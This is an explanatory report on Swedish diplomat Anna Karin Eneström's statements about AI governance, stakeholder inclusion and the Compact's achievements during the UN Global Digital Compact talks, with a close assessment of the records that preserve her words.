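# Anna Karin Eneström's public statements on AI governance and digital cooperation

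## Who is Anna Karin Eneström, and in what role did she speak about AI?

Anna Karin Eneström, born in 1961, is a Swedish diplomat who served as Sweden's ambassador to the United Nations in New York from January 2020 through September 2024. In her last two years there, she co-led the talks that produced the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), a non-binding UN agreement on digital cooperation that includes provisions on governing artificial intelligence (AI). Her co-leader was first Rwanda's ambassador and then Zambia's. Her known public statements on AI come from those talks.

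According to Sweden Abroad's *Bio Ambassador Anna Karin Eneström*, on the Swedish foreign ministry's embassy website, Eneström holds a master's degree in law from Uppsala University and previously served as both ambassador and special envoy to Pakistan and Afghanistan, and as Sweden's representative on the European Union's Political and Security Committee. She led Sweden's successful candidacy for a seat on the UN Security Council. She had also worked at the Swedish mission to the UN as legal adviser and head of its political section, and as deputy chef de cabinet in the office of a President of the General Assembly. The Assembly's President picks ambassadors to run negotiations, and Eneström had held one such job before the Compact. The United Nations' *International Migration Review Forum (IMRF)* lists her and Kenya's ambassador, Martin Kimani, as co-facilitators of talks on peacebuilding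 finance from May 2022.

Eneström's statements on AI matter because she and another ambassador drafted the Compact as its co-facilitators, not because she is an authority on AI. Co-facilitators also run consultations and seek agreement on the text. She and her partner weighed requests from 193 Member States and from many companies, engineers and campaigners, and turned them into text for governments to negotiate.

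### The Compact

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed a digital compact in the report *Our Common Agenda*. According to the Datasphere Initiative's *Global Digital Compact Consultations* (2023), the report came out in September 2021, and the Compact was to be agreed at a Summit of the Future three years later. The Compact was to set out shared principles for an "open, free and secure digital future for all", according to *Global Digital Compact Informal Roundtable discussions* (2023) by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. Suggested subjects included connectivity, a unified internet, people's choices over their data, human rights online, and accountability for discrimination and misleading content.

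AI grew in importance after Eneström took the job, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A speaker at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy, later said that release had "turbocharged" digital cooperation.

In the adopted text of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, governments set themselves five objectives:

1. Close digital divides and speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 development goals that Member States set in 2015 for the year 2030.
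2. Widen inclusion in the digital economy and share its benefits.
3. Foster a safe and open digital space that respects human rights.
4. Advance responsible and equitable ways of governing data.
5. Enhance the international governance of AI for the benefit of humanity.

The fifth objective is solely about AI, which also appears elsewhere in the text, for example in a promise under the first objective to develop open AI models. The text covers only the non-military domain, so it does not address autonomous weapons.

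The Compact is legally an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wider agreement on international cooperation. The General Assembly adopted the two together as a resolution, not a treaty, so parliaments did not have to ratify it and courts cannot enforce it. Governments use the phrase "we commit" throughout to make a political promise. In the October 2023 letter of appointment from the United Nations (2023), the Assembly's President wrote that the Compact would be annexed to the Pact only "if intergovernmentally agreed".

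### From appointment to adoption

The United Nations lists the first letter about the Compact's co-facilitators under 27 October 2022. It paired Eneström with Claver Gatete, Rwanda's ambassador. Most of what followed is on the process page of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*. The two ambassadors first held a meeting for governments on 30 January 2023, then two meetings in February that included stakeholders, the UN's word for participants other than governments. Between 27 March and 14 June they held eight thematic consultations, called deep dives. The one on AI and other emerging technologies lasted three hours on the morning of 25 May, and the one on digital trust and security was that afternoon. At an earlier deep dive, the Assembly's President called the presence of scientists, companies and civil society "really useful" (Kőrösi, 2023, *Meeting organized by Global Digital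 Compact co-facilitators*). In September 2023 the co-facilitators circulated a letter summarizing what they had heard.

On 10 October 2023 a new Assembly President reappointed Eneström, this time alongside Chola Milambo of Zambia. She was therefore the only co-facilitator to chair both the consultations and the negotiations, serving from the first consultation to adoption.

*Statement by co-facilitator of Global Digital Compact* (Eneström, 2024), addressed to an ITU working group, gives the clearest account of the next steps. Further informal consultations in February and March would be followed by written comments on a suggested framework, a "zero draft" (the UN's name for a first full text), and then negotiation. Stakeholders could speak during the consultations. Only Member States would negotiate, though the co-facilitators promised to look for ways to keep others engaged.

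They presented the zero draft on 5 April 2024. Eneström asked governments to try to finish a first reading on 12 April, according to the transcript in *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024) from Digital Watch, a website that tracks digital policy. Uganda, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, asked for more time to consult capitals.

Some changes over the following months are easy to trace. Eneström counted ten guiding principles in the zero draft; the adopted text has thirteen. Milambo introduced the last objective as governing "emerging technologies, including AI". By the second revision, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) of 26 June, AI came before emerging technologies, and the adopted objective mentions only AI.

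On 19 September 2024, Eneström told an audience at the Carnegie Council, a nonprofit that works on ethics in international affairs, that negotiators were "hopefully" in the last stages. World leaders adopted the Pact and the Compact at the Summit on 22 September.

### What a co-facilitator can say

Co-facilitators have a narrow mandate. When an earlier Assembly President, María Fernanda Espinosa Garcés, appointed Eneström's predecessor, Olof Skoog, to a similar task, his instructions were to consult Member States in an "open, inclusive and transparent manner" and produce a declaration for the Assembly to consider. Co-facilitators can propose wording but cannot impose it. Their influence depends on every delegation believing they have treated its requests fairly, and a co-facilitator who campaigned for one view of AI would give governments that disagreed a reason to distrust the draft.

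Eneström's language was cautious. In her speech presenting the zero draft, she used the phrase "we have sought to" about ten times: to reflect contributions, to limit descriptive references, to list the relevant SDGs. She said the text tried to balance the benefits of digital technology against its risks, and a process run by governments against the need for everyone else's cooperation. Such statements are good evidence of what the co-facilitators thought governments might accept, but weaker evidence of what Eneström personally believed, especially because "we" usually meant two ambassadors from countries with different interests. Even at the Carnegie Council, where the tone was freer, she noted that the proposal for a scientific panel on AI was "not yet agreed".

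She also wasn't presenting Sweden's national position in this role. According to the Swedish Government's *World’s first framework for digital governance adopted by UN* (2024), Ebba Busch, the deputy prime minister, represented the government at the Summit and delivered the national address. Busch's remarks there are Swedish policy and can't be attributed to Eneström as her own view.

### The surviving statements

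Only a few of Eneström's appearances left a text that can be quoted with confidence. The earliest is *Remarks on the ongoing process of the UN Global Digital Compact*, a joint statement by Eneström and Gatete that Eneström delivered by video to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The text is undated, but UNCTAD's *Intergovernmental Group of Experts on E-commerce and the Digital Economy, sixth session* (2023) lists a contribution from her under 11 May 2023, at a meeting in Geneva. The official summary in UNCTAD's *Report of the Intergovernmental Group of Experts on E-commerce* (2023) closely matches the text, down to the order of the eight deep-dive themes. The deep dive on AI was still two weeks away, so the remarks cannot reflect what was said there.

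The remarks are marked "Check against delivery", a standard warning that the speaker may have departed from the written text. One sentence is garbled, which is unsurprising in speaking notes that nobody corrected afterwards.

The ITU statement of 1 February 2024 is also a written text, which the working group's secretariat circulated the next day. It seems to reuse older notes, most likely talking points from late 2023, because Eneström refers to a paper circulated during "this year's" High Level week, the Assembly's annual gathering of leaders in September. In February 2024, that can only mean September 2023. The statement may therefore reflect the co-facilitators' thinking from a little before its date.

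Those notes may go back to 7 December 2023, when Eneström and Milambo gave two briefings in Geneva. The first was at ITU headquarters. ITU's *Briefing by Co-Facilitators of the Global Digital Compact* lists the agenda and participants but includes no remarks. The second was at UNCTAD's eWeek conference. UNCTAD's head, Grynspan (2024), confirmed in *Advancing an inclusive digital economy* that both ambassadors briefed stakeholders there. The only account of what they said is Digital Watch's *Briefing on the Global Digital Compact* (2023), a software-generated summary of the recording.

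That summary illustrates the problems with all the machine-made records. In one passage it expands "GDC", the Compact's initials, as "Global Governance of Data, Algorithms, and Compute", which is not the name of any UN process. Under Eneström's own heading it mixes statements with phrases such as "the discussion also highlighted", so a reader cannot tell her opinions from those of other participants. One line, the warning against duplicating existing work, has support elsewhere because it lists the same six UN bodies and forums that Eneström named in the ITU statement.

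The errors continue into 2024. Digital Watch's *First round of informal consultations with member states, observers and stakeholders* (2024) names "Ambassadors Chula and Milambo" as opening the 12 February consultation. This splits Chola Milambo into two people and omits Eneström, even though the passage is filed under her name. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024) names the hosts on 29 February as "Ambassador Djula and Ambassador Ennerström". Digital Watch attaches a disclaimer to all these pages and does not guarantee their accuracy.

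The 5 April record is better because it is a running transcript with clear handovers between the two ambassadors. It still has "Sierra draft" where it should have "zero draft". More seriously, the Group of 77's statement follows Eneström's closing words with no new speaker label, so a careless reader could attribute the bloc's demands on technology transfer and national sovereignty to her. The transcript is a fair guide to what she covered that day, but the UN's own video is the authority for exact wording.

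The Carnegie Council's transcript is the fullest and most useful record of Eneström speaking about AI. She and Milambo separately answered questions from a moderator and the audience, so, unusually, it is clear which of them said what.

| Date | Occasion | Record | Value as evidence of Eneström's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2023 | Roundtables in Geneva with civil society and companies | Programme listing by ITU | Shows that she was on the programme |
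| 11 May 2023 | UNCTAD expert group, by video | Prepared text of Eneström and Gatete; summary by UNCTAD | Good, but joint and perhaps not verbatim |
| 7 December 2023 | ITU headquarters, Geneva | Agenda from ITU | No remarks to quote |
| 7 December 2023 | UNCTAD eWeek, Geneva | Machine-made summary by Digital Watch | Lead only |
| 1 February 2024 | ITU working group | Written text of Eneström | Good, but on behalf of both co-facilitators |
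| 12 February 2024 | Consultation with governments | Machine-made report by Digital Watch | Lead only; confuses speakers |
| 29 February 2024 | Consultation with governments | Machine-made report by Digital Watch | Lead only; garbles names |
| 5 April 2024 | Presentation of the zero draft | Machine-made transcript by Digital Watch | Usable for substance, not exact wording |
| 19 September 2024 | Panel in New York | Full transcript by the Carnegie Council | Best available |

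Milambo told the panel's audience that Eneström would leave at the end of the month. She left the UN post on 30 September 2024, eight days after the Compact's adoption, so she did not represent Sweden in the Assembly's later talks on the Compact's AI bodies. The United Nations' *New Permanent Representative of Sweden Presents Credentials* describes her successor, Nicola Clase, as a former ambassador to Finland and the United Kingdom. Eneström became ambassador to South Africa in 2025, and in October 2026 the Embassy of Sweden in Pretoria's *About us* still named her as head of the mission, which also represents Sweden in Botswana, Namibia and Lesotho.

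## What did Eneström say about AI's benefits, risks and human rights?

Eneström usually spoke of AI as one of several digital technologies, with benefits to share and risks to manage. She seldom named a specific benefit or risk. Almost all the exceptions come from the Carnegie Council panel of September 2024, where she said a few sentences each about inequality, energy use, human control and human rights.

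### Benefits and risks

The earliest version of this idea was about technology in general. In their remarks to UNCTAD in May 2023, Eneström and Gatete wanted cooperation to ensure that technology "serves humanity in all dimensions and does not work against it". They mentioned AI only as the sixth of eight deep-dive themes.

In February 2024, Eneström twice used the phrase "harness the benefits and manage the risks" in *Statement by co-facilitator of Global Digital Compact, Ambassador Anna Karin Eneström* (2024). She first used it to report what the consultations had supported, referring to digital technologies in general. She used it again to describe the agreement she hoped to reach, this time adding "the rapid development of artificial intelligence". Like other parts of the statement, the phrase may date from late 2023. Eneström had addressed the same ITU working group on 17 October that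 year, in *Remarks from Ambassador Anna Karin Eneström* (2023).

Speaking only about AI at the Carnegie Council, she similarly said that it brings "a lot of opportunities, but there are also challenges", and that everyone should have a part in the decisions.

AI became more prominent over these 16 months, though not steadily. At the United Nations consultation of 29 February 2024, according to Digital Watch's transcript, Eneström told governments that the chapter on emerging technologies and AI was a placeholder "pending ongoing UN discussions". She stressed that this was temporary and would not apply to the zero draft, due five weeks later. Uganda, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked why the chapter was a placeholder. It did not want General Assembly resolutions on AI, then under discussion, to settle matters before the Compact's negotiators reached them.

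Her audiences also explain part of the rise. The UNCTAD meeting was about e-commerce, while the Carnegie panel was about how to make AI work for everyone. Saying more about AI at the panel doesn't necessarily mean she had changed her mind about its importance.

### Inequality as a choice

The panel's moderator asked whether the two ambassadors still felt optimistic about digital cooperation. Eneström did, for reasons that had more to do with the UN than the technology: agencies such as the ITU had already done much of the work, the consultations had been inclusive, and there was a real need for an agreement.

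Her main argument about how digital technology affects societies was that people could "choose if we want to have a more equal world" or let inequalities grow. She said they needed to use digital tools, including AI, to close the gaps.

The *SDG Digital Acceleration Agenda* (2023), a joint report by the ITU and UNDP, the UN's development agency, similarly argues that digital technologies amplify both good and bad effects, so a country that introduces them carelessly can worsen its existing inequalities. The two agencies noted that 259 million more men than women used the internet in 2022.

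Eneström did not say who "we" are, which is the weak point of the argument. Governments can choose equality only as far as they control the technology, and private companies build and own much of it. The United Nations text that leaders adopted three days later addresses this more directly. Its sixth principle is that fair inclusion in the digital economy requires "tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power". Eneström did not mention market power at the panel or explain how AI might widen inequality. Milambo took up the second point, arguing that unequal access to data could lead to unequal development.

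### The 70 percent figure

Eneström said the right use of digital tools could "push the implementation of the SDGs by 70 percent", a figure she credited to Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the head of the ITU, who was on the same panel. Minutes later, Bogdan-Martin thanked her for using "my 70 percent" but gave a different version, saying AI could help accelerate every SDG and 70 percent of the SDG targets.

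The number comes from the report by ITU and UNDP, published in September 2023 with the Boston Consulting Group as a partner. The agencies judged that digital technologies could speed up progress on 119 of the 17 goals' 169 targets, or 70 percent. Only 22 targets explicitly call for data or digital technology. For others, the report describes plausible uses, such as precision farming to raise the incomes of small food producers, or telemedicine to extend health coverage.

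The original figure is therefore a share of targets. A target that digital tools would help slightly counts the same as one they would transform. Eneström presented this as an amount of progress, which the count doesn't measure. Bogdan-Martin kept the count but replaced digital technologies with AI. That also goes beyond the original finding, because the agencies' category included mobile money, online property registers and ordinary phones.

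The same report does contain an estimate of size, which is much more modest. ITU and UNDP compared countries' digital development with their scores on a 100-point SDG index. Among lower-middle-income countries, the 20 percent whose digital infrastructure grew fastest gained 5.9 points between 2010 and 2020, while the rest gained 4.2, a difference of 1.7 points, or 40 percent. Among high-income countries, the gains were 3.6 and 2.5 points.

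The agencies cautioned against reading this as cause and effect. Richer and faster-growing countries tend to improve on both measures, and a country could improve on each independently. The agencies measured internet access, phone and broadband subscriptions, and the price of mobile data, so the comparison isn't evidence about AI in particular.

Even if Eneström's version were true, the world would still be far from meeting the goals. The world's average score rose 3.9 points between 2010 and 2020, from 63.1 to 67.0. If progress had been 70 percent faster, the score would have risen about 6.6 points and still been about 30 points short of the goal.

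This looks like a slip in paraphrasing a colleague, and Bogdan-Martin did not correct it. But Eneström said she was "always using" the line, so she may well have repeated it to other audiences. Governments were more careful in the Compact, which describes AI's "immense potential" to accelerate progress on all the SDGs but gives no number.

### Energy and the environment

An online audience member asked the panel about AI's environmental effects. Milambo answered first, pointing to the energy and water that data centres consume. Eneström agreed and admitted that early discussions could easily overlook the problem because people saw AI's advantages, including its uses for the climate. She called energy consumption and the wider footprint a "true discussion that we need to follow up".

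Her account of the early discussions has some support. According to Digital Watch's summary of the United Nations consultation in February 2024, Brazil complained that the talks had neglected the link between digital technology and the environment.

Eneström said this was why the environment was "one of the 12 principles". The adopted Compact has 13, but the United Nations draft of 26 June 2024 had 12, so she was probably remembering an earlier version. The principle added later concerns finance, training and technology transfer for developing countries. The environment comes fifth in both lists.

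The change in wording matters more than the change in number. Between June and September, negotiators removed most of the specific language about the footprint that Eneström described:

| Subject | Draft of 26 June 2024 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Harm named in the principle | Heavy resource use, significant carbon emissions and electronic waste | Unspecified "negative environmental impacts" |
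| Use of resources | Measures to reduce energy, water and mineral consumption | Measures to increase resource efficiency and conserve natural resources |
| Digital infrastructure | Design that can achieve net-zero emissions by 2050, with data centres named | Sustainable design, with no date and no mention of data centres |

Resource efficiency is a weaker aim than lower consumption, since a data centre can become more efficient and still use more electricity as it grows. The adopted section on AI includes a promise of efforts to address the potential harm of emerging technologies to the environment, but no target. Eneström was right that the environment was among the principles, but someone who heard only her answer would expect the Compact to contain more about energy than it does.

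### Human control and military uses

Chloe Schwenke, an ethicist in the audience, asked how human moral judgment would remain part of AI development, beyond the protection of human rights. Eneström called ethics and the human dimension "really key" and said human control over AI was "in the document".

The adopted United Nations text uses a slightly different term, "human oversight". It appears in the introduction, in the ninth principle and in the section on AI, where governments promise to promote "robust human oversight of artificial intelligence systems". The ninth principle applies it from before a technology is designed until it goes out of use.

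Control and oversight overlap, but people who control a system can direct or stop it, while people who oversee it might only check its results and report problems. The Compact does not define oversight, so a government could claim to provide it without being able to intervene in time. Eneström may not have intended the stronger meaning of "control", since it is the usual word in debates about autonomous weapons and she turned to military uses immediately afterwards.

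Her answer also left most of Schwenke's question open. The Compact relies mainly on human rights law. For AI ethics, it refers governments to a recommendation by UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. It does not set out how developers should weigh competing moral views.

Eneström held that human control also mattered in military AI, but that this discussion belonged to other parts of the Pact for the Future. This matches the Compact's limit to the "non-military domain". In the United Nations draft of June 2024, those words applied only to a few provisions on cybersecurity. By September, negotiators had extended them to the whole Compact. They had also removed a reference to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, from the list of the Compact's foundations.

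### Human rights

Eneström spoke only briefly about human rights. Scott Campbell of the UN human rights office had told the panel that existing human rights law could provide safeguards for the design and use of AI. Eneström later thanked the office for "very good cooperation" in New York and Geneva, and said that human rights had been "upfront" and were one of the Compact's principles.

That is a fair description of the Compact. Human rights are its third principle, after inclusive participation and development, and governments promise to protect them online and offline. Under one of the five objectives, governments also commit to setting up safeguards against harm from digital technologies, including checks for risks to people's rights and ways for victims to obtain a remedy. In the section on AI, they promise to pursue its benefits and reduce its risks "in full respect of international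 law". They only "call on" companies to respect rights, and the Compact has no means of making companies comply.

Human rights were less prominent in Eneström's own speeches. She mentioned them in her UNCTAD remarks only as the title of a deep dive, and did not mention them in her February 2024 ITU statement. Even at the Carnegie Council, she did not say which rights AI might threaten or how.

The Compact's support for the human rights office became more guarded during the talks. In the June draft, governments took note of plans for a "UN Digital Human Rights Advisory Service", which would use existing resources to advise governments, companies and others. In the adopted text, the service has no formal name or listed clients, and it must work within the office's existing mandate and depend on voluntary funding. Governments were plainly unwilling to promise the office new money. Eneström's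 praise for the office does not conflict with this, because it was about cooperation during the talks.

### Risks that do not appear

In her texts for UNCTAD, the ITU and the Carnegie Council, Eneström did not mention the risk that people could lose control of highly capable AI systems, or that criminals and terrorists could use AI to cause mass casualties. Her remark about human control comes closest to the first risk, but she was answering a question about ethics and did not describe a loss of control.

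These omissions do not show that she thought the risks were small. The same texts also leave out job losses, AI-generated deception and biased data, although the Compact addresses all three with provisions on retraining workers, labeling AI-generated material and auditing data for bias. She was explaining a negotiated text and answering questions, and nobody on the panel asked her about catastrophic risk. The co-facilitators' June draft already included a sentence recognizing that emerging technologies create "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known", and governments kept it.

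## Who did Eneström think should take part in decisions about AI?

Eneström thought everyone with a stake in AI should be heard, and that governments should decide. At the Carnegie Council, she called for "an inclusive process in taking decisions" about AI's future. On the same panel, she said AI governance would go to the General Assembly "for further discussions and decisions". Only Member States vote in the General Assembly.

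The second half of that answer came with the co-facilitators' mandate, so it does not show whether she would have chosen that rule herself.

### Consultation first, then negotiation

In her ITU statement of February 2024, Eneström said stakeholders had a key role in digital cooperation "in line with the Tunis agenda", the 2005 agreement that closed the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit on how the internet could serve development. She said governments and stakeholders should therefore listen to each other "during the consultative phase". Only Member States would then negotiate. She promised to "explore ways to keep stakeholders engaged", but did not offer them a seat in those talks or a say over the wording.

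The United Nations calendar shows how the two groups moved apart:

| Period | Who met | Format |
|---|---|---|
| March to June 2023 | Governments and stakeholders together | Eight deep dives |
| February and March 2024 | Governments one day, stakeholders the next | Two rounds of consultations |
| April to September 2024 | Governments, to negotiate | Four separate online sessions for stakeholders |

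The four online sessions had six and a half hours between them. The two deep dives on 25 May 2023 alone had six.

At the Carnegie Council, Eneström called the whole 18-month process "truly inclusive". She cited the deep dives, which she said had 500 to 700 participants, with civil society, companies and UN agencies "on equal footing with the Member States". Her description fits only the stage in the first row of the table. By the time she spoke, governments had been negotiating for about five months, and a listener could easily have thought the equal footing had lasted throughout.

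This equality was also limited. The deep dives had no text to negotiate, so being equal meant having the same chance to speak and ask questions. Four weeks before the panel, the Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism, a group of companies and organizations that run parts of the internet, used the same phrase to ask for more. In its *Statement at stakeholder consultation on Revision 3 of Global Digital Compact* (2024), the coalition wanted all groups involved "on equal footing" in policy decisions about how the internet runs.

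### How a deep dive worked

Eneström and Gatete chose the eight themes after their first consultations in early 2023:

1. Digital inclusion and connectivity
2. Internet governance
3. Data protection
4. Human rights online
5. Digital trust and security
6. AI and other emerging technologies
7. Global digital commons
8. Faster progress on the SDGs

The co-facilitators sent out guiding questions beforehand. Their letter for the session on AI was dated 19 May 2023, six days before the meeting. Stakeholders registered to take part and could join remotely.

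At each deep dive, briefers introduced the topic, then participants shared their views and asked questions. In their UNCTAD remarks, the co-facilitators said they selected briefers for technical expertise and also sought a mix of stakeholder groups and "equitable gender and geographical representation". One participant, Omar Faruque, later said he had spoken for children at every thematic session.

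Eneström and Gatete then had to condense all this into an issues paper, which they circulated in September 2023 and which Eneström called "our assessment". Some participants could not find their points in it. At a session recorded in the Internet Governance Forum's *Global Digital Compact And Beyond* (2023), Emma Gibson of the Alliance for Universal Digital Rights said the paper left out online gender-based violence and freedom of expression. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, replied that the co-facilitators had carefully explained why gender cut across all the themes, but this did not answer her complaint about the two missing subjects.

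### Building on what already existed

Eneström told the ITU group that participants in the consultations had said the Compact "should not duplicate existing forums and processes". Speaking for the co-facilitators, she added that "we want and need to build on achievements already made". She asked how the group saw the Compact fitting with the twenty-year review of WSIS, due in 2025. At the Carnegie Council she described her task as bringing together work that the ITU and others had already begun.

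Institutions in Geneva had several reasons to care. The ITU and UNCTAD are based there and had worked on digital policy for decades, but the Compact's negotiators and the technology envoy were in New York. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which came out of WSIS, also had a mandate that ended in 2025. In December 2023, Indonesia asked Eneström and Milambo whether the Compact might succeed the IGF, according to Digital Watch's machine-generated summary.

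Thirty-five organizations and two individuals warned in the *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (19 July 2024) that moving digital policy to New York would make it harder for them to take part, because the UN restricts their entry there. They expected states and groups from the developing world to lose the most.

Both sides cited small countries in their arguments. At the IGF in 2023, Gill said that more than 160 countries should not have to run "from forum to forum" to follow digital policy, since only a few governments and companies could afford to. Raúl Echeberría, from the private sector, thought new UN bodies would add to the burden. Who was right depended on whether the Compact would replace existing meetings or add more.

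The Secretary-General had proposed an annual digital cooperation forum, and Bangladesh supported it in February 2024, according to Digital Watch's summary of that month's consultation. The co-facilitators left the forum out of their first draft. In *Internet Governance and the Global Digital Compact* (2024), ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, attributed the omission partly to objections from the technical community. ICANN also welcomed the draft's support for the Internet Governance Forum.

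On 19 August 2024 the leaders of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), Vint Cerf and Carol Roach, wrote to Eneström and Milambo. They praised the pair's "good faith and diligence" but feared that the third revision would set up "a parallel track" of UN digital work outside WSIS. They were pleased that it called the IGF the main platform for discussing "Internet governance issues". The civil society groups had read the same words as a demotion, because earlier drafts had given the forum a broader remit covering public policy related to the internet.

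The rule against duplication was less useful for AI, where the drafts proposed new bodies, so it mattered who would design them. Global Partners Digital, a human rights group, asked in its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024) that all stakeholders have a say in the design. Eneström held that the General Assembly would decide on the proposed scientific panel. She also wanted a link between the panel's discussions and policy decisions "by Member States and others", but did not explain who the others were or what they would decide.

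### The Global South

Eneström spoke generally of inclusion and, as in her Carnegie remarks on inequality, of a more equal world. She did not use the term "Global South" in her UNCTAD, ITU or Carnegie texts. In the UNCTAD remarks, she and Gatete promised regional balance among speakers and passed on requests for affordable internet access and digital skills.

Milambo made the fuller argument. He told the Carnegie audience that the negotiators' disagreements were small compared with the problems of countries like Zambia, and that 2.6 billion people were still offline. A drought had left his country with power cuts of 17 hours a day. Such a country could hardly attract a data centre, and people could not use AI without "the electricity to run a computer".

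Milambo also thought existing international institutions, including financial ones, did not represent the world's diversity. He wanted the new AI bodies to avoid this failing, and he wanted language models to reflect all voices.

Eneström, who spoke next, agreed "very much" and called his point about inclusivity "extremely important". She therefore endorsed the call for representative AI bodies, but added no argument of her own about which countries lacked influence or how to give them more. Later, after he described the power cuts, she said she agreed "with everything that has been said" and turned to the environment. That remark is too general to attribute his argument about electricity to her.

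It is also uncertain how well the consultations reached poorer countries. Gill said at the IGF that more than 7,000 entities had contributed and that there had been regional meetings in Africa, Latin America and Asia. But Echeberría had recently met parliamentarians from around the world in Montevideo and found that most did not know about the process. Remote access helped people who could not travel to New York, but only if they had an internet connection.

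### The critics

Complaints about access began well before the negotiations. At the IGF in October 2023, Valeria Betancourt of the Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network, said stakeholders were not getting information in time and did not know how the UN would use their contributions. Jordan Carter, an internet governance specialist speaking personally, asked governments to move "from consulting us to involving us". Both pointed to WSIS, where stakeholders had been closer to the negotiations. Four months after the IGF, Eneström cited the WSIS Tunis Agenda to support a model that kept stakeholders out of the negotiations.

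The complaints grew sharper in July 2024, when governments were considering the third revision under a silence procedure, in which a draft counts as agreed unless a state objects by a deadline. At least one state objected. The UN had published the earlier revisions but not this one, and the civil society groups asked how they could endorse a text "negotiated only among States".

The Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism (2024) followed with a joint statement in August. Its 19 signatories said they could not tell how their contributions had affected the drafts, according to *TCCM Statement on the UN Process Related to the Global Digital Compact* from DENIC, Germany's domain registry. They also objected that the May and June consultations had both begun at 10 a.m. in New York, which is 2 a.m. in New Zealand, where one signatory is based. Many of the signatories run domain registries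 and already had a voice in the IGF and similar forums, so they could lose influence if decisions moved to governments.

Southern groups worried instead that companies had too much influence. *A Global Compact for Digital Justice* (2023), Digital Watch's machine-generated summary of another IGF session, reports that Nandini Chami doubted the multistakeholder approach could hold global platforms to account. At the co-facilitators' briefing at UNCTAD that December, Sreeja Sen warned that the consultations must not become a proxy for multinational companies. In early 2024, Grynspan pointed to an imbalance between countries, saying that fewer than five had received 94 percent of funding for AI start-ups over the previous five years.

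This objection is a bigger problem for Eneström's model than the demand for more access, because giving companies and small campaign groups equal standing does not give them equal resources. She does not reply to it in her surviving texts. Neither those texts nor the public statements of the groups involved show how much companies influenced governments in private.

### What changed

The drafts changed more than the rules did. The Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism's *Statement to the GDC Rev1 Meeting* (2024), delivered on 21 May, thanked the co-facilitators for stronger references to WSIS and fewer overlapping forums. Global Partners Digital had complained in April that the zero draft ignored market dominance, and the adopted text does mention concentrated market power. But governments negotiated that text, and the public record does not show whose request persuaded them.

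The UN eventually published the third revision, and the co-facilitators held a 90-minute online session about it on 22 August. They had held similar sessions in April, May and June, and the UN calendar lists no reason for this one, though the timing suggests a response to the complaints.

Companies and their critics both spoke that day. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, welcomed the chance to comment. According to IT for Change's *Input at the Virtual Consultation on Rev. 3* (2024), a coalition of Southern groups listed five gaps in the draft, including that it did not mention new money for development and left the status quo in data governance in place. UNGIS, a group of UN agencies, praised the co-facilitators' efforts to be inclusive. The technical coalition was still asking them to publish the remaining schedule and explain what happened to stakeholders' comments.

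ICANN's *Key Takeaways from the U.N. Global Digital Compact Process* (2024), published after the adoption, defended the co-facilitators on the grounds that the General Assembly's rules of procedure had "severely limited" their attempts to involve others. ICANN also complained that valuable feedback was lost because there were no recordings, transcripts or notes. The UN did post video of several consultations with governments, but the complaint may be true of the sessions for stakeholders.

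The rules are a good but incomplete defence for Eneström. Gill pointed out in 2023 that negotiators of a UN cybercrime treaty had found ways to consult stakeholders between sessions. He also advised stakeholders to work through their own governments' delegations, and ICANN gave similar advice a year later, but this only works for stakeholders whose governments are willing to listen.

The co-facilitators of the 2025 WSIS review, which also ended in the General Assembly, went further and set up an Informal Multistakeholder Sounding Board to involve more stakeholders. According to CADE's *Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism welcomes WSIS+20 outcome on internet governance* (2025), the coalition that had criticized the Compact's process praised the review's process as inclusive and transparent.

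## What did Eneström say the Compact achieved, and what has happened since?

Eneström made more modest claims about the Compact than the officials around her did. In a United Nations article after its adoption, the technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said it contained "the first truly universal agreement on the international governance of artificial intelligence". The Swedish Government called the whole Compact the first framework for global governance of digital technology.

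Eneström is not on record using either phrase. She came closest at the Carnegie Council three days before the adoption, when she described the co-facilitators' task as putting together "a comprehensive framework for adoption by all Member States". She was describing the framework's breadth and who was meant to adopt it.

### Was it the first?

Two earlier texts make Gill's claim hard to defend as he worded it. UNESCO's 193 members adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, although the United States had left the organization by then and had no part in it. In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI without a vote.

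The co-facilitators knew both texts well. According to Digital Watch, Milambo named the Assembly's resolution as a source for the AI chapter's priorities when presenting the zero draft two weeks after the Assembly adopted it. The adopted Compact cites UNESCO's recommendation by name.

Governments had already agreed on principles for AI, but in the Compact they promised to set up two UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue). Gill's claim is correct if "governance" means standing bodies like these.

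"Universal" also needs a qualification. Gill called the adoption unanimous, but *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China for Now*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, says that Russia and Argentina dissociated themselves from the Compact. A government that dissociates itself from a text lets it pass but announces that it is not part of the agreement.

The WSIS agreements of 2003 and 2005 count against Sweden's version, since they covered internet governance and digital development and the Compact reaffirmed them. A later Government of Sweden page, *Sweden's foreign policy work with human rights and digital issues*, makes the narrower claim that the Compact is the "first comprehensive agreement on digital issues". A special adviser in Gill's office was more careful, telling Euronews (2024) that it was "the most comprehensive global agreement to date on digital cooperation".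 The adviser's version is the easiest to defend and the closest to Eneström's.

### What the negotiators gave up

Francesco Lapenta, who directs an institute for innovation studies at John Cabot University, told the Carnegie panel that he had seen fundamental language disappear between drafts. He asked the co-facilitators to name one thing that should have stayed in.

Milambo said the level of ambition "did come down a bit", citing the loss of a dashboard for tracking progress against targets. Eneström first said they had lost nothing else, then added that she and Milambo had wanted "really concrete commitments" that people could measure, and "some of these we had to let go". She was proud that they had kept the ambition, and moments later described the remaining commitments as still measurable.

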